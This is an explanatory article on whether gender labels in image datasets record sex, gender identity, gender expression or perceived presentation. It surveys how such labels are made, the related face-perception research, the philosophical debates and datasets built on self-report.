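# Gender labels in image datasets: do they record sex, gender identity or gender expression?

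## What a gender label on a photograph can mean

An image dataset is a collection of pictures that researchers use to train and test programs that recognise, sort or describe images. Many datasets label the people in the pictures, and one of the most common labels is gender, given as "male" or "female", or "man" or "woman". Usually nobody asked the people themselves. Dataset makers increasingly take their pictures from the web, and whoever supplies the label may know only how a person looks in the photograph.

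The makers of image datasets rarely explain how they assigned gender labels. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, reviewed the documentation of 92 face databases mentioned in recent research papers. In 33 of them, the makers had labelled every picture by race or gender. All 33 had gender labels, and 15 also had race labels. Almost all used two gender categories, under the heading "sex" in some databases and "gender" in others. The makers of only four described how they had assigned the gender labels, and only two of those cited a source for their categories. A reader who finds "male" beside a picture therefore often cannot tell which of at least four things the word refers to.

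### Four meanings

Sex is a person's biological classification, based on chromosomes, gonads, hormones and anatomy. In the National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a panel that advised the US National Institutes of Health treats sex as a cluster of traits that need not all correspond to a single sex. The panel cites an estimate that about 1.7 percent of people have an intersex trait, meaning that their sex traits do not all match. Sex traits can also change later in life, for example through surgery. Bauer (2022), in *Sex and Gender Multidimensionality in Epidemiologic Research*, recounts how cancer researchers for decades used the word "woman" in records as a proxy, or stand-in, for having a uterus, although many women had had hysterectomies. When researchers corrected for this, estimates of uterine cancer incidence rose by 30 to 100 percent across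 US states.

Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both, neither or something else. Trans people have a gender different from the one assigned at birth. Non-binary people have a gender that is not simply man or woman.

Gender expression is how a person shows gender outwardly, through clothes, hair, grooming, posture and manner. *Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) gives the examples of a man who wears visible make-up and a woman who has short hair and wears no make-up. Both go against what people expect in many Western settings, but he is still a man and she is still a woman.

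Perceived gender presentation is the gender an observer reads from someone's appearance, which may differ from what the person meant to express. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) divides gender expression into how people express and feel about their gender and how others perceive it. Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023), in *VISOGENDER*, define the perceived kind as an outside annotator's inference from cues including facial features, stereotypical clothing and hair. Observers may not know which cues they relied on. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, cites sociologists who found that people judge one another's gender by posture, dress and voice, then justify the judgement by physique.

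Sex traits, gender identity, gender expression and perceived gender can each change while the other three stay the same. Surgery that removes the gonads alters a person's sex traits but not their identity, their clothes or how strangers see them. Someone may come to understand herself as a woman without yet telling anyone. A man may start wearing a little mascara that no one notices. A woman who wears the same suit in two cities may be taken for a man in only one of them.

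Researchers differ on how sharply to separate these things. Quaresmini and Zanotti want sex, gender and gender expression "understood as independent from each other". The Organization for the Study of Sex Differences, in its 2026 policy statement *Twenty years of sex and gender science in health research*, calls sex and gender conceptually distinct but deeply entangled, and often hard to separate in practice. Both positions are compatible with the four usually agreeing. Most people are cisgender (not trans), and most dress more or less as others expect, so a label based on appearance will often be right in every sense. Bauer calls the further assumption that they always agree "cisnormativity".

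### One photograph

Suppose a dataset contains a photograph, labelled "male", of someone on a railway platform. The person has short dark hair and a dark suit, and is seen from behind with no face visible. Whether "male" refers to sex, gender identity or gender expression determines what the labeller has claimed and what would show the claim to be wrong.

| If "male" refers to | the labeller asserts that | and is wrong if |
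|---|---|---|
| sex | the person has male sex traits | an examination or medical record shows otherwise |
| gender identity | the person is a man by his own account | the person, when asked, gives another answer |
| gender expression | the person is presenting as masculine | the person explains the suit and haircut differently, say as office dress |
| perceived gender presentation | people who see the picture take the person for a man | fresh observers mostly answer "woman" or "can't tell" |

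The person on the platform might be a cisgender man, a cisgender woman, a trans man or a non-binary person, and the picture could be identical in all four cases. To check the label as a statement about sex or gender identity, someone would have to find the person. Gender expression is only partly visible, since the photograph shows the hair and the suit but not what the wearer meant by them. Observers can check only perceived gender presentation from the photograph alone. In that sense, "male" may be a correct label for a woman, but only relative to some group of observers in a given place and decade.

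The words used for gender labels don't show which meaning a dataset maker had in mind. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, use "male" and "female" for perceived gender expression, to stay consistent with earlier work. Hall and colleagues prefer "masculine" and "feminine" because "male" and "female" suggest biological sex, and *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) uses "predominantly feminine" and "predominantly masculine".

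### Where the labels come from

The simplest source of a gender label is an annotator. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) paid crowdworkers to label 28,315 people in COCO, a widely used set of photographs with five human-written captions each. The workers saw one person at a time in a blue box and chose a gender or "unsure". Three workers judged each person and the majority decided, so the label records how the person's gender appeared to strangers. Workers labeled 47.4 percent of the people male, 23.7 percent female and 26.6 percent unsure, with no consensus on the remaining 2.2 percent, even though the researchers had already left out everyone who appeared too small. Workers disagreed most often about children, people with obscured faces and people whose features go against stereotype. The researchers' example of the last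 group is a woman with short hair, but they too had only the picture to go by when they called her a woman.

Taking gender labels from existing captions takes less work than collecting new ones. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in visual datasets, follows a common rule for COCO. It labels an image male if at least one caption contains "man" and none mentions "woman", and vice versa for female. *REVISE* describes the result as perceived expression and states that nobody can infer gender identity or sex assigned at birth from an image. Caption writers, though, guess gender freely. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) collects cases from COCO, including a snowboarder who is small in the frame with an obscured face, a person cuddled up in bed whom most writers described as female, and many barely visible people whom writers called men.

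Two checks of caption-based labels gave different results. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) reports that three evaluators reviewed 400 images and upheld 95 percent of the labels for men and 92 percent of those for women. Most conflicts arose where the evidence was vague or hidden and the caption writers had relied on context or stereotype. Zhao and colleagues compared 5,413 caption labels with those from their own annotators. The two sets agreed on 66.3 percent of the images and contradicted each other on 1.4 percent. For the other 32.3 percent, the annotators could not reliably give one gender, for instance because the person was too small or because people of different genders appeared together. This evidence suggests that captions rarely label a man as a woman or a woman as a man, but that they give a gender in cases, such as the person on the platform, where someone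 allowed to answer "unsure" would have done so.

Dataset makers can look up the gender of famous people. *A Scalable Approach for Facial Action Unit Classifier Training* (Fung and McDuff, 2019) took the gender of 1,995 celebrities from biographical data in an online knowledge database. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2018) used actors' profiles on the film site IMDb, which gave wrong labels when a profile picture showed a co-star. It then ran a commercial classifier over 150,000 pictures and rejected every one where the classifier's gender label differed from IMDb's. This removes the mislabelled co-stars, but it would also remove any actor whose appearance leads the classifier to a different gender from the listed one, so the cleaned data may make appearance seem a better guide to gender than it is.

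A label based on a biography or pronouns uses information that a photograph doesn't contain. If that information follows the person's own account, the label comes close to recording gender identity. Some dataset makers nevertheless call such labels something else. The documentation for *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) lists "perceived gender" among the labels for its celebrity faces, but gives preferred pronouns as the source.

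At the largest scale, models label the images used to train other models. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labeled a collection of about 400 million web images and their accompanying text this way. Three vision-language models first sorted a sample of 3 million boxes, each drawn around a detected person, into female, male, mixed and unclear. The researchers kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models agreed on, and used 80 percent of these to train a classifier, which they then ran on about 200 million boxes. Its accuracy on held-out boxes was 97.2 percent, which measures how well it reproduces the consensus of the three models. In a separate check on 648 images, it never labeled as male a person whom two human annotators saw as female, or the reverse. It sometimes assigned a gender where the humans had chosen "unclear", and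 the researchers traced some of these cases to clothing on a person who was mostly hidden.

The last source of a label is the pictured person, who can self-report it. The National Academies panel recommends that people identify themselves whenever possible, and that researchers not use one of these concepts as a proxy for another. Image datasets seldom meet either standard, and a partial attempt can put different kinds of information under one label. *It is not Sexually Suggestive, It is Educative* (2023) presents a dataset of TikTok videos in which the "gender expression" label is based on the annotator's perception for the vast majority of videos. For the others, it is based on information the annotators found in the video, the profile or the hashtags.

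### What the labels are for

One use of gender labels is to train gender classifiers, models that output a gender category for an image. Using them on people, usually on their faces, is called automatic gender recognition. Quaresmini and Zanotti describe the usual process, in which the system finds and crops the face, corrects for size and lighting, extracts features and assigns a category. Such a system would have no face to work on in the platform photograph, but one that takes in the whole body, like that of Girrbach and colleagues, might well output "male". A classifier's categories depend on its training examples. *Sex and Gender in the Computer Graphics Research Literature* (Dodik, Sellán and colleagues, 2022) warns that a classifier trained on portraits from a society with strict norms of dress may learn that short hair means man. Keyes lists applications including faster searches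 of face databases, adverts that change with the viewer, and alarms for when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a changing room.

Misgendering someone means treating or describing them as a gender other than the one they say they are. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), stress the harm it does to trans people. Quaresmini and Zanotti call it algorithmic misgendering when an automatic system makes the mistake.

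Gender labels are also used in image descriptions, such as captions for blind users. Many researchers now advise against naming a person's gender in these descriptions and recommend physical details instead, but such details can also suggest gender. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected ratings of 316 physical descriptions from 304 people in the United States, who associated 53 percent of them significantly more with one gender than with the others.

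Labels let researchers count who appears in a dataset, as when Zhao and colleagues showed that COCO has two males for every female. They also let researchers report a model's performance separately for each group of people, which is called disaggregated evaluation. *Data Cards* (2022), a proposal for documenting datasets, includes an example that gives this as the reason to keep perceived-gender labels, with the caveat that nobody can label gender identity from images. Hall and colleagues built their 690 pictures to test whether a model links "her" to a doctor who looks feminine as reliably as "his" to one who looks masculine. The TikTok dataset includes gender labels solely for evaluating bias.

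These uses do not all require the same fact about the person. People disagree about which of the four meanings, if any, a label based only on a picture can justifiably have, and whether anyone should make such labels at all. Some hold that the label records sex, which observers can usually recognise from a person's visible features. Others hold that only the pictured person can supply the label, since gender is that person's own sense of self. Many dataset makers take the label to record only perceived gender presentation, meaning how the person looks to an observer. Critics of automatic gender recognition hold that nobody should infer gender from images, whatever the label is called.

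## The view that the label records sex

According to the first view, the word "male" beside a photograph means what it means on a birth certificate. This view combines two claims, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that "man" and "woman" name the sexes, so anyone who writes "man" beside a picture has described the person as an adult human male. The second is that a picture usually shows enough for an observer to identify the person's sex correctly.

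### What faces give away

Adult men are on average taller and broader-shouldered than adult women, and their faces differ too. In the early 1990s psychologists tried to measure how well people can tell sex from the face alone. Bruce, Burton and colleagues (1993), in *Sex discrimination*, minimised the cues from hairstyle, make-up and facial hair and asked people whether each face was male or female. According to Fellous (1997), in *Gender Discrimination and Prediction on the Basis of Facial Metric Information*, 13 viewers in that test judged 180 photographs and got more than 95 percent right. Burton, Bruce and Dench (1993), in *What's the difference between men and women?*, hid the hair under swimming caps, and viewers still got 96 percent right.

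Bruce and colleagues then looked for the cues viewers used. They showed viewers laser scans of heads, which keep the shape of a face but lose its eyebrows and skin texture. Viewers did considerably worse on the scans than on photographs of people with their hair hidden and eyes closed. They still did quite well when the scan showed a three-quarter view, where the depth of the face is easiest to see. The average male face had a more protruding nose and brow and a more prominent chin and jaw. Altering the noses and chins on the scans made the heads look more masculine or more feminine. Viewers evidently respond in part to the underlying shape of the face, which does not depend on hairstyle.

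Measurements alone can also separate most male faces from female ones. Burton and colleagues measured the faces of 91 men and 88 women and looked for a formula to tell them apart. A formula using 12 distances from the front view classified 85 percent correctly, and one using a mixture of 16 two-dimensional and three-dimensional measurements classified 94 percent correctly. Fellous objected that the front-view formula would probably do worse on faces it had not been fitted to. He fitted his own formula, which used only five distances, to 52 photographs, and it correctly classified 90 percent of 57 new faces with various expressions.

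A defender of the sex view can add that nearly everyone would get the same label whether it recorded sex, gender identity or gender expression. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 93.5 percent of people aged 16 and over said their gender identity matched their sex registered at birth. Only 0.5 percent said it was different, and some of them may have misread the question. The other 6 percent gave no answer. If those figures are roughly right, someone who guesses sex from faces will be wrong more often because they misread a face (about 4 percent of the time in the swimming-cap experiment) than because the person is trans.

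A photograph doesn't show chromosomes or gonads, but that by itself is a weak objection to the view that the label records sex. A visible sign can be good evidence of something invisible. Birdwatchers, for example, identify a species by its plumage, although plumage is not what makes a bird a member of that species. The useful questions are how good the visible evidence is, and whether it is evidence of sex rather than gender identity or expression.

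### Taking sex from official records

Some datasets take their labels from government records rather than guesses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition programs on photographs from government files. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people, from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Each of the four collections included entries for sex and age. *Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms* (Ngan and Grother, 2015) had used similar files to score gender classifiers from six developers. The best classifier matched the record on 96.5 percent of nearly a million images.

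The agency still works this way. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, reports error rates for five regions of birth, five age groups and "two sexes". Sex is easier to justify as a category here than in most datasets, because the tests measure how often a program mistakes one person for another, and NIST attributes such errors mainly to anatomical similarity between faces. It therefore compares people of the same sex, age group and region, who are the most likely to look alike. The vocabulary also distinguishes sex from gender, at least on paper. A NIST-published set of comments on a technical standard includes a definition of gender as a social classification that people generally establish "through self-declaration or self-presentation" and that may change.

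However, the sex entry in an official record depends on how it was made. A visa file presumably follows the applicant's passport, while an arrest record may follow whatever the booking officer put down. Delano (2023), in *Sex Trouble*, a summary of work with Kendra Albert on machine learning from health records, points out that many trans people update their identity documents, so someone reading a patient's file may be unable to tell whether "F" means sex assigned at birth or current gender. Albert and Delano call this "sex confusion". Government testers Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, discarded the race labels that came with their arrest photographs as unreliable but kept using the sex labels.

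Few researchers have files like these. For a picture taken from the web, the only support for the view that the label records sex is what the picture shows and what the label's words mean.

### Whether "woman" is a sex word

In *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020), the philosopher Alex Byrne argues that to be a woman is to be an adult human female, regardless of social role, self-understanding or appearance. He appeals to dictionaries and to several considerations about how people use the word "woman". English has words for the adult females of many species, such as "hen" and "mare", so one would expect a word for adult human females, and "woman" is the only candidate. People can also know that someone was a woman when the only relevant thing they know is that her skeleton belonged to an adult female.

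Byrne's argument from reversed roles is the most relevant to pictures. He considers a society in which females dress, work and behave as males do elsewhere, and males as females do. Byrne thinks that speakers would still call the females "women". If so, a suit and short hair are at most evidence that the person on the railway platform is a man, and they are poor evidence in a place where women dress that way. Under Byrne's definition, a trans woman is not a woman unless she is female. His critics take this as a reason to reject the definition.

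Robin Dembroff, also a philosopher, replied in *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender* (2021). Dembroff's main objection is that Byrne sets out to show that "woman" has no social meaning, but his evidence shows at most that it has a biological one, and a word can have both. Dembroff also questions Byrne's use of ordinary speech as neutral evidence. Many people grow up believing that everyone is naturally and permanently one of two sexes, and that gender simply follows. How they speak will reflect that belief, so using their speech as neutral evidence that the belief is true begs the question. Byrne answered in *Gender Muddle* (2021), and the two still disagree.

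For image labels, the argument matters most where nobody defined the terms. COCO's caption writers used "man" and "woman" as ordinary English words, and researchers later turned those words into gender labels. If Byrne is right, the caption writers were making claims about sex, whether or not they had good grounds for them. If Dembroff is right, a caption that calls someone a woman may be a claim about sex or about a social position, and the word alone doesn't show which. Dataset makers can avoid this ambiguity by defining their labels. For example, one who defines "predominantly feminine" as a description of appearance has not made a claim about sex, whatever "woman" means in English.

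### How far computer vision assumed it

Much of the research on gender classifiers assumed something like the sex view, usually without arguing for it. To measure how much, Keyes searched the full archives of the seven pattern recognition journals and conferences with the highest H-index, a measure based on citations. Keyes used the abstracts to select papers that either worked on gender recognition or used it as a test case for a more general method. This gave 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017, most of them in the last ten years of that period.

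Keyes then read the text and graphs of each paper for explicit or implicit signs of three assumptions: that gender has only two categories, that it cannot change, and that it lies in the visible structure of the body.

| Assumption about gender | Papers focused on gender | Papers using it as a test case | All 58 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Immutable | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
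| Physiological | 82.1% | 40% | 60.3% |

The best-known example of treating gender as immutable comes from one paper's discussion of its program's mistakes, which includes a picture labelled "female" with the comment "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes reads this as a case in which the researchers saw female clothing on a body they took for male and concluded that the person had to be a man. On this reading, it did not occur to them that the person might be trans or might simply dress unconventionally. The comment fits the view that the label records sex, because the researchers had only the label and the picture to go on and gave anatomy more weight than anything else they could see.

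The three percentages are not equally good evidence for the view that the label records sex. Keyes counted a paper as treating gender as binary if its dataset had only male and female labels and the paper did not remark on it. A researcher who wanted to record how people look to strangers could also use two labels, so the 94.8 percent is better evidence of how few categories the field used than of what it thought they meant. It is harder to tell whether a paper treats gender as immutable when it never discusses the matter, and some of the coding is a judgement call. Keyes counted one paper because it listed gender with age and race as "biological traits". The physiological assumption comes closest to the view that the label records sex. It appears in 35 of the 58 papers, and in more than four-fifths of those that were about gender. Several of the other papers relied on grooming instead, such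 as the observation that a person with a goatee is more likely to be male and less likely to wear lipstick.

Keyes also looked at 12 papers that used gender classifiers as a tool, mostly to study social media. None mentioned trans people or noted any limits to how the classifier defined gender. By using the software, the researchers had also adopted its assumption, though they were interested in social rather than anatomical differences between men and women.

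Later reviews found little change. Scheuerman and colleagues' survey of face databases found that almost all of them used two gender categories. Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024), in *From language to algorithm*, collected 50 papers on facial and gender recognition from 2010 to 2020, with two people coding each one. Seven considered trans people, and only one of those looked beyond male and female. Two of the seven tried to find facial features that stay the same when someone takes hormones, so that a program could still recognise the person. Thieme and colleagues interpret this as assuming an underlying true gender that transition cannot alter. The researchers could answer that they wanted to recognise individuals, and that stable features help with this whatever one thinks about gender. The sample is less systematic than Keyes's, since Thieme and colleagues searched until they had 50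 papers, but it reaches three years further and includes authors in 27 countries.

### Where the evidence runs out

In the experiments on faces, people could tell men from women with the hair hidden, but they may have used signs of grooming as well as anatomy. Fellous reports that the most important distance in the formula Burton and colleagues built from front views was the thickness of the eyebrows, which people pluck. *Sex discrimination* also found that eyebrows and skin texture were important cues. *The role of pigmentation in face perception*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the eyes and lips stand out more from the rest of the face in women than in men, and that viewers use this contrast to judge sex. Eyeliner and lipstick increase the same contrast. Removing make-up from a test photograph removes some of the grooming, but it can't restore plucked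 eyebrows.

A classifier that read sex directly should be equally accurate for women of all ages. Yet every algorithm that Ngan and Grother tested was less accurate for older women, with accuracy declining after age 50. Most were least accurate for people from Taiwan and Japan, where they misclassified men as women more often than the reverse. The study did not establish the causes, which might include facial features, ageing or hairstyles. The results show that the algorithms were responding to features that vary among people of the same sex.

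A popular version of the sex view appears in The College Fix's *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity*, a news item about a 2019 test of commercial systems. It took the errors on trans people as a sign that the software detects immutable facts about sex. But it also reports that half of the systems labelled a long-haired man as a woman, and that the error rate for trans men was roughly 30 percent. Software that recognised sex would have labelled nearly all the trans men female, giving an error rate close to 100 percent.

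High accuracy does not settle whether the label records sex either. Sex, identity and appearance agree in the great majority of people, so a program or an annotator that tracks any one of them will score well against the other two. A 96 percent match with official records is what one would expect whether viewers saw sex or a mixture of anatomy and grooming. Only results for people in whom the three differ can separate these explanations, and the early experiments were not designed around such people. One paper in Thieme and colleagues' collection provides a little evidence of this kind. A program classified 58.6 percent of pictures of trans women as female before facial surgery and 93.7 percent afterwards, although the surgery did not change the women's chromosomes or gonads.

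The label on any one picture is a guess about that person, and it is wrong more often for some people than for others. Ngan and Grother calculated that, to be 99 percent certain that a person is female, a system that admits only women to some place would have to turn away 10 percent of the women who came. Errors of that kind are acceptable to a dataset maker who only wants the approximate share of men in a million pictures, provided that errors in the two directions roughly balance.

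If the label is a guess at someone's sex, it also matters how sex is defined. The estimate that 1.7 percent of people have an intersex trait comes from a 2000 review by Melanie Blackless, Anne Fausto-Sterling and colleagues, who counted anyone who departs from the standard male or female pattern in chromosomes, gonads, hormones or genitals. Leonard Sax, a physician, replied in 2002 with a figure of 0.018 percent. He counted only people whose chromosomes and bodily appearance point to different sexes, or whose bodies cannot readily be classified as either. Most of the difference comes from late-onset congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormonal condition that accounts for about 1.5 of the 1.7 percentage points and which Sax excluded. Most people who have it are unambiguously male or female by every other measure, though it gives some women facial hair. Sax also left out men with an extra X chromosome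 and women with only one.

The two figures measure different things. Sax's is the better guide to how often "male or female?" lacks a straightforward answer, while the higher one indicates how often some sex trait is atypical. Even Sax's figure would give about 36,000 cases among the roughly 200 million boxes that Girrbach and colleagues labelled, if the people in them were typical of the population. Some women, for example, have XY chromosomes and internal testes but look female, because their bodies do not respond to male hormones. An annotator will label such a woman "female". Whether that label records her sex correctly depends on which trait the dataset maker had in mind, and most dataset makers have never specified one.

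In January 2025 a US executive order defined sex, for federal purposes, as an immutable classification as male or female. It defined a female as a person who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and a male as one who belongs to the sex that produces the small one. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by For Women Scotland, that "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex, even for a trans person with a gender recognition certificate. The court said it was not defining "woman" for any purpose beyond that Act.

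Both rules establish which fact counts in law, but a photograph of an adult still doesn't show which sex the person belonged to at conception. The rules can change what a record means. The US order also told agencies to make passports and visas follow its definition, and in November 2025 the US Supreme Court let the passport policy operate while a lawsuit against it continued. Older documents followed other rules. In Britain, at the time of the ruling, a trans woman could hold a passport marked "F" while counting as a man under the Equality Act. A dataset that copied her passport would record her as female, and an annotator who saw only her picture quite possibly would too.

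## The view that only the pictured person can supply the label

On the second view, a gender label should record gender identity, so only the pictured person can supply it. A photograph doesn't show gender identity, and a passport office learns it only if the person states it. The trans woman whose passport is marked "F" is therefore the only one who can tell a dataset maker which label belongs with her picture.

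Better pictures would not help much. If the person on the railway platform turned round and the photographer filmed them for an hour, an annotator would learn a good deal about how the person looks and moves, but people of different genders could look and move that way.

One objection to this view is that guessing works anyway, because appearance and identity agree for nearly everyone. On the census figures for England and Wales, a labeller who recorded everyone's sex as registered at birth would have matched the stated identity of more than 99 percent of the people who answered, but would have been wrong about every trans person among them. The errors always fall on this small group, and nobody can find out which labels are wrong without asking.

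### Knowing best and having the right to say

Philosophers say a person has first-person authority when their statements about themselves carry more weight than other people's statements about them. If a man says his tooth hurts, others normally take his word for it. In *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009), the philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher argued that trans politics should start from the principle that trans people have this authority over their own gender.

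A person's word about their own gender might carry special weight because they know best, which is the epistemic reading of first-person authority. On the ethical reading, other people have no right to overrule them, whoever knows best. Under the definition of the ethical kind in *Gender as a Self-Conferred Identity* (Rea, 2022), it is ethically inappropriate for others to attribute to a person a different gender from the one that person claims. Suppose a woman at a party says she wants to go home, and her brother announces that she doesn't. He may know her moods well enough to be right, but on the ethical reading he still has no right to overrule her.

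These readings lead to different objections to a stranger's label. If people merely know their own gender best, the problem is that annotators get some labels wrong, so the objection weakens as their guesses improve and would not apply to a classifier that made no mistakes. If others have no right to decide, an annotator who labels someone without asking may overstep even when the guess is correct.

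Rea reads Bettcher as claiming only the ethical kind of authority. In *First-Person Authority over Gender*, Woollard (2026) reconstructs Bettcher's argument. Bettcher begins with what she takes to be the dominant practice, in which saying "I'm a woman", or dressing as one, tells other people about one's genitals. Because genitals are private, people signal them through clothes and manner, and those who signal "wrongly" face condemnation or violence. Some trans communities have developed a different practice, in which saying "I'm a woman" tells other people nothing about one's body.

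Bettcher argues that, within that practice, the speaker uses the sentence to take on a category, for personal or political reasons, rather than to make a report. She adopts an understanding of herself that gives her reasons to act in some ways and not others. Bettcher calls this existential self-identification and compares it to claiming to be a philosopher, which commits a person to taking the norms of philosophy seriously but leaves them free to argue with those norms. Only the speaker can take on a category for herself, and others owe it to her, as an autonomous agent, to accept that she has done so.

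This view goes further than the claim that identity is hidden. Some future instrument might detect a hidden identity, but on Bettcher's account there is nothing to detect until the person has claimed a category. Woollard concludes that an observer can at most be justified in thinking that a certain gender would make sense for someone who hasn't claimed it.

Woollard also allows that a person can claim a gender simply by accepting the one assigned at birth, without ever thinking about it. This helps defenders of guessing, because most men in holiday photographs have claimed to be men in this way, so "man" is still a good guess for a stranger who looks like one. One needs the ethical reading to object to guessing itself, and not only to wrong guesses.

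### Whether people can be wrong about their own gender

Burkay Ozturk objects to both readings in *The Negotiative Theory of Gender Identity and the Limits of First-Person Authority* (2017). He argues that the epistemic reading assumes people are unrealistically reliable about themselves. The worry is understandable, since people often misjudge their own motives and feelings. He says the ethical reading implies a duty never to reject anyone's self-identification, and he finds a duty without exceptions implausible.

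Woollard gives up the exceptions clause but keeps the speaker's authority. On her view, a gender claim can fail, for instance when it reflects neither who the speaker really is nor a genuine political commitment. This lets us dismiss someone who claims an absurd gender to mock trans people. But to show that a sincere claim has failed, an outsider would have to compare the whole pattern of a person's actions with that person's understanding of their own life, and outsiders almost never know enough to do this. It also proves little if someone can't explain themselves well. Woollard imagines telling a hostile questioner that she loves her partner because he does the dishes every night. The questioner might conclude that she only values the help, but the dishes stand for a commitment to an equal partnership that she couldn't put into words on the spot.

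Woollard discusses a harder case from another philosopher, Graham Bex-Priestley. A man says that, to him, being a man means being committed to war and violence, yet he lives peacefully. Woollard answers that his peaceful life doesn't show he is wrong about his gender, because he was never reporting that he met a standard. She adds that questioning him about his reasons to check would usually invade his privacy.

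Woollard does not think the ethical reading is enough by itself. In one of her examples, from Gus Turyn, Dana meets a non-binary person called Chris in a bar. Dana says "they" all evening to avoid giving offence, but believes that Chris is really a man. Her behaviour is faultless, yet Chris would still have reason to feel hurt on finding out what she believed. If Dana ought to believe Chris, then Chris's word must be good evidence. Otherwise, Dana could fairly complain that she was morally required to believe something false. Woollard therefore defends all three readings: claiming a gender normally makes it the person's gender, the person is in the best position to know whether the claim has succeeded, and others should respect the claim.

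Much of this dispute makes no practical difference to a dataset. Dana could type "non-binary" beside Chris's picture, and the label would be the same whether or not she believed it. In *Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting*, Ozturk proposes a compromise he calls "weak" first-person authority, which gives people a right to recognition when they can defend their self-identification against challenges. No dataset maker could put thousands of strangers through such challenges, and trying to would mean asking for far more private information than the label justifies.

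Alex Byrne defines a woman as an adult human female, and on that definition a person's say-so cannot make her one. Woollard, following Bettcher, grants that denying someone's gender may be correct by the standards of the dominant practice, but replies that the practice itself is abusive and rests on false beliefs about sex. Anyone who accepts Byrne's definition will reject that reply, so the dispute remains. Dataset makers can avoid this dispute by recording a person's own answer in a column headed "gender identity", because Byrne's argument concerns the word "woman" and not how people think of themselves.

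### How to ask

In 2022, a National Academies panel recommended two questions for surveys in English. The first asks what sex the person was assigned at birth, on their original birth certificate. The second asks "What is your current gender?" and offers female, male, transgender and "I use a different term", with a space to write one. American Indian and Alaska Native respondents also see "Two-Spirit". Comparing the two answers identifies trans respondents, including a trans woman who answers the second question with "female".

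Asking only the second question would suit many image datasets, because it records gender identity and a trans woman can answer it without revealing that she is trans.

US federal policy has since turned against the panel's advice. The January 2025 executive order that defined sex as fixed at conception also told agencies that their forms should list male or female and not request gender identity. *Casual Conversations v2* (Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed government practice to design a dataset for Meta. At the time, the US passport had an "X" for another gender identity, and the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints offered "non-binary". Both have since withdrawn these options. The order binds federal agencies, so a company that builds a dataset can still use the panel's wording.

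The wording of the question affects the answers people give. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, people who spoke little English were more likely than others to be counted as trans, probably because some misunderstood the question. Trans people are a small share of the population, so even a low rate of misreading among everyone else can produce more mistaken trans responses than correct ones.

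### Two datasets built on asking

Some dataset makers now collect pictures directly from people who agree to take part and describe themselves. Meta and Sony made two of the largest such datasets to test whether models work equally well for different groups. Meta's consists of short videos of people talking (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023, *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset*). Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, is a set of photographs that Sony presented in *Nature* in November 2025. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, document how the company made it, and a Scimex press notice, *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, gives the number of countries it covers.

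| | Casual Conversations v2 (Meta) | FHIBE (Sony) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| People | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Countries | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam | 81 countries or regions |
| What people reported | gender | pronouns |
| Could they decline? | yes | yes |
| Payment | paid, at an unstated rate | at least the minimum wage where they live |
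| Withdrawal | at any time | at any time, with no loss of pay |

The first version of Meta's Casual Conversations dataset, recorded only in the United States, offered "male", "female" and "other". For the second, Hazirbas and colleagues found a glossary with more than 25 genders but decided that a list that long would tire participants. They chose seven answers. Four combine "cis" or "transgender" with "man" or "woman", a fifth is "non-binary", and the last two let people write in their own term or decline to say. The researchers avoided "other" because survey guidelines warn that it can sound dismissive. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Casual Conversations v2* (2023), participants could also give some of their information in their preferred language. The free-text box and the choice of language matter in a country such as India, where "hijra" is an established category that the list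 doesn't include.

The list has no plain "woman" option, a drawback that the National Academies question avoids. A trans woman must disclose that she is trans, call herself cis, decline to answer or type "woman" into the box. The definitions that participants saw are also loose, describing a transgender person as someone whose gender identity "and/or expression" differs from what the culture expects of their birth sex. Read literally, that includes a cisgender woman who wears men's suits.

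Sony asked for pronouns instead. Its staff and contractors checked the answers only for systematic errors, and Hutiri and Hoag explain that Sony takes them at face value because there is no way to validate them. This is first-person authority in practice, though the stated reason is closer to the epistemic reading than the ethical one. By contrast, Sony's terms of use forbid users to predict the gender of anyone in the pictures, even if they could do so accurately. Meta's licence likewise bars users from training models on the gender labels.

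Pronouns usually match gender identity, but not always. A non-binary person may use "she", and someone who is not ready to come out may use the pronouns that colleagues expect. One passage of Sony's datasheet lists "gender identity" and "biological sex" among the things people reported about themselves, but the full list of fields includes pronouns but neither of these.

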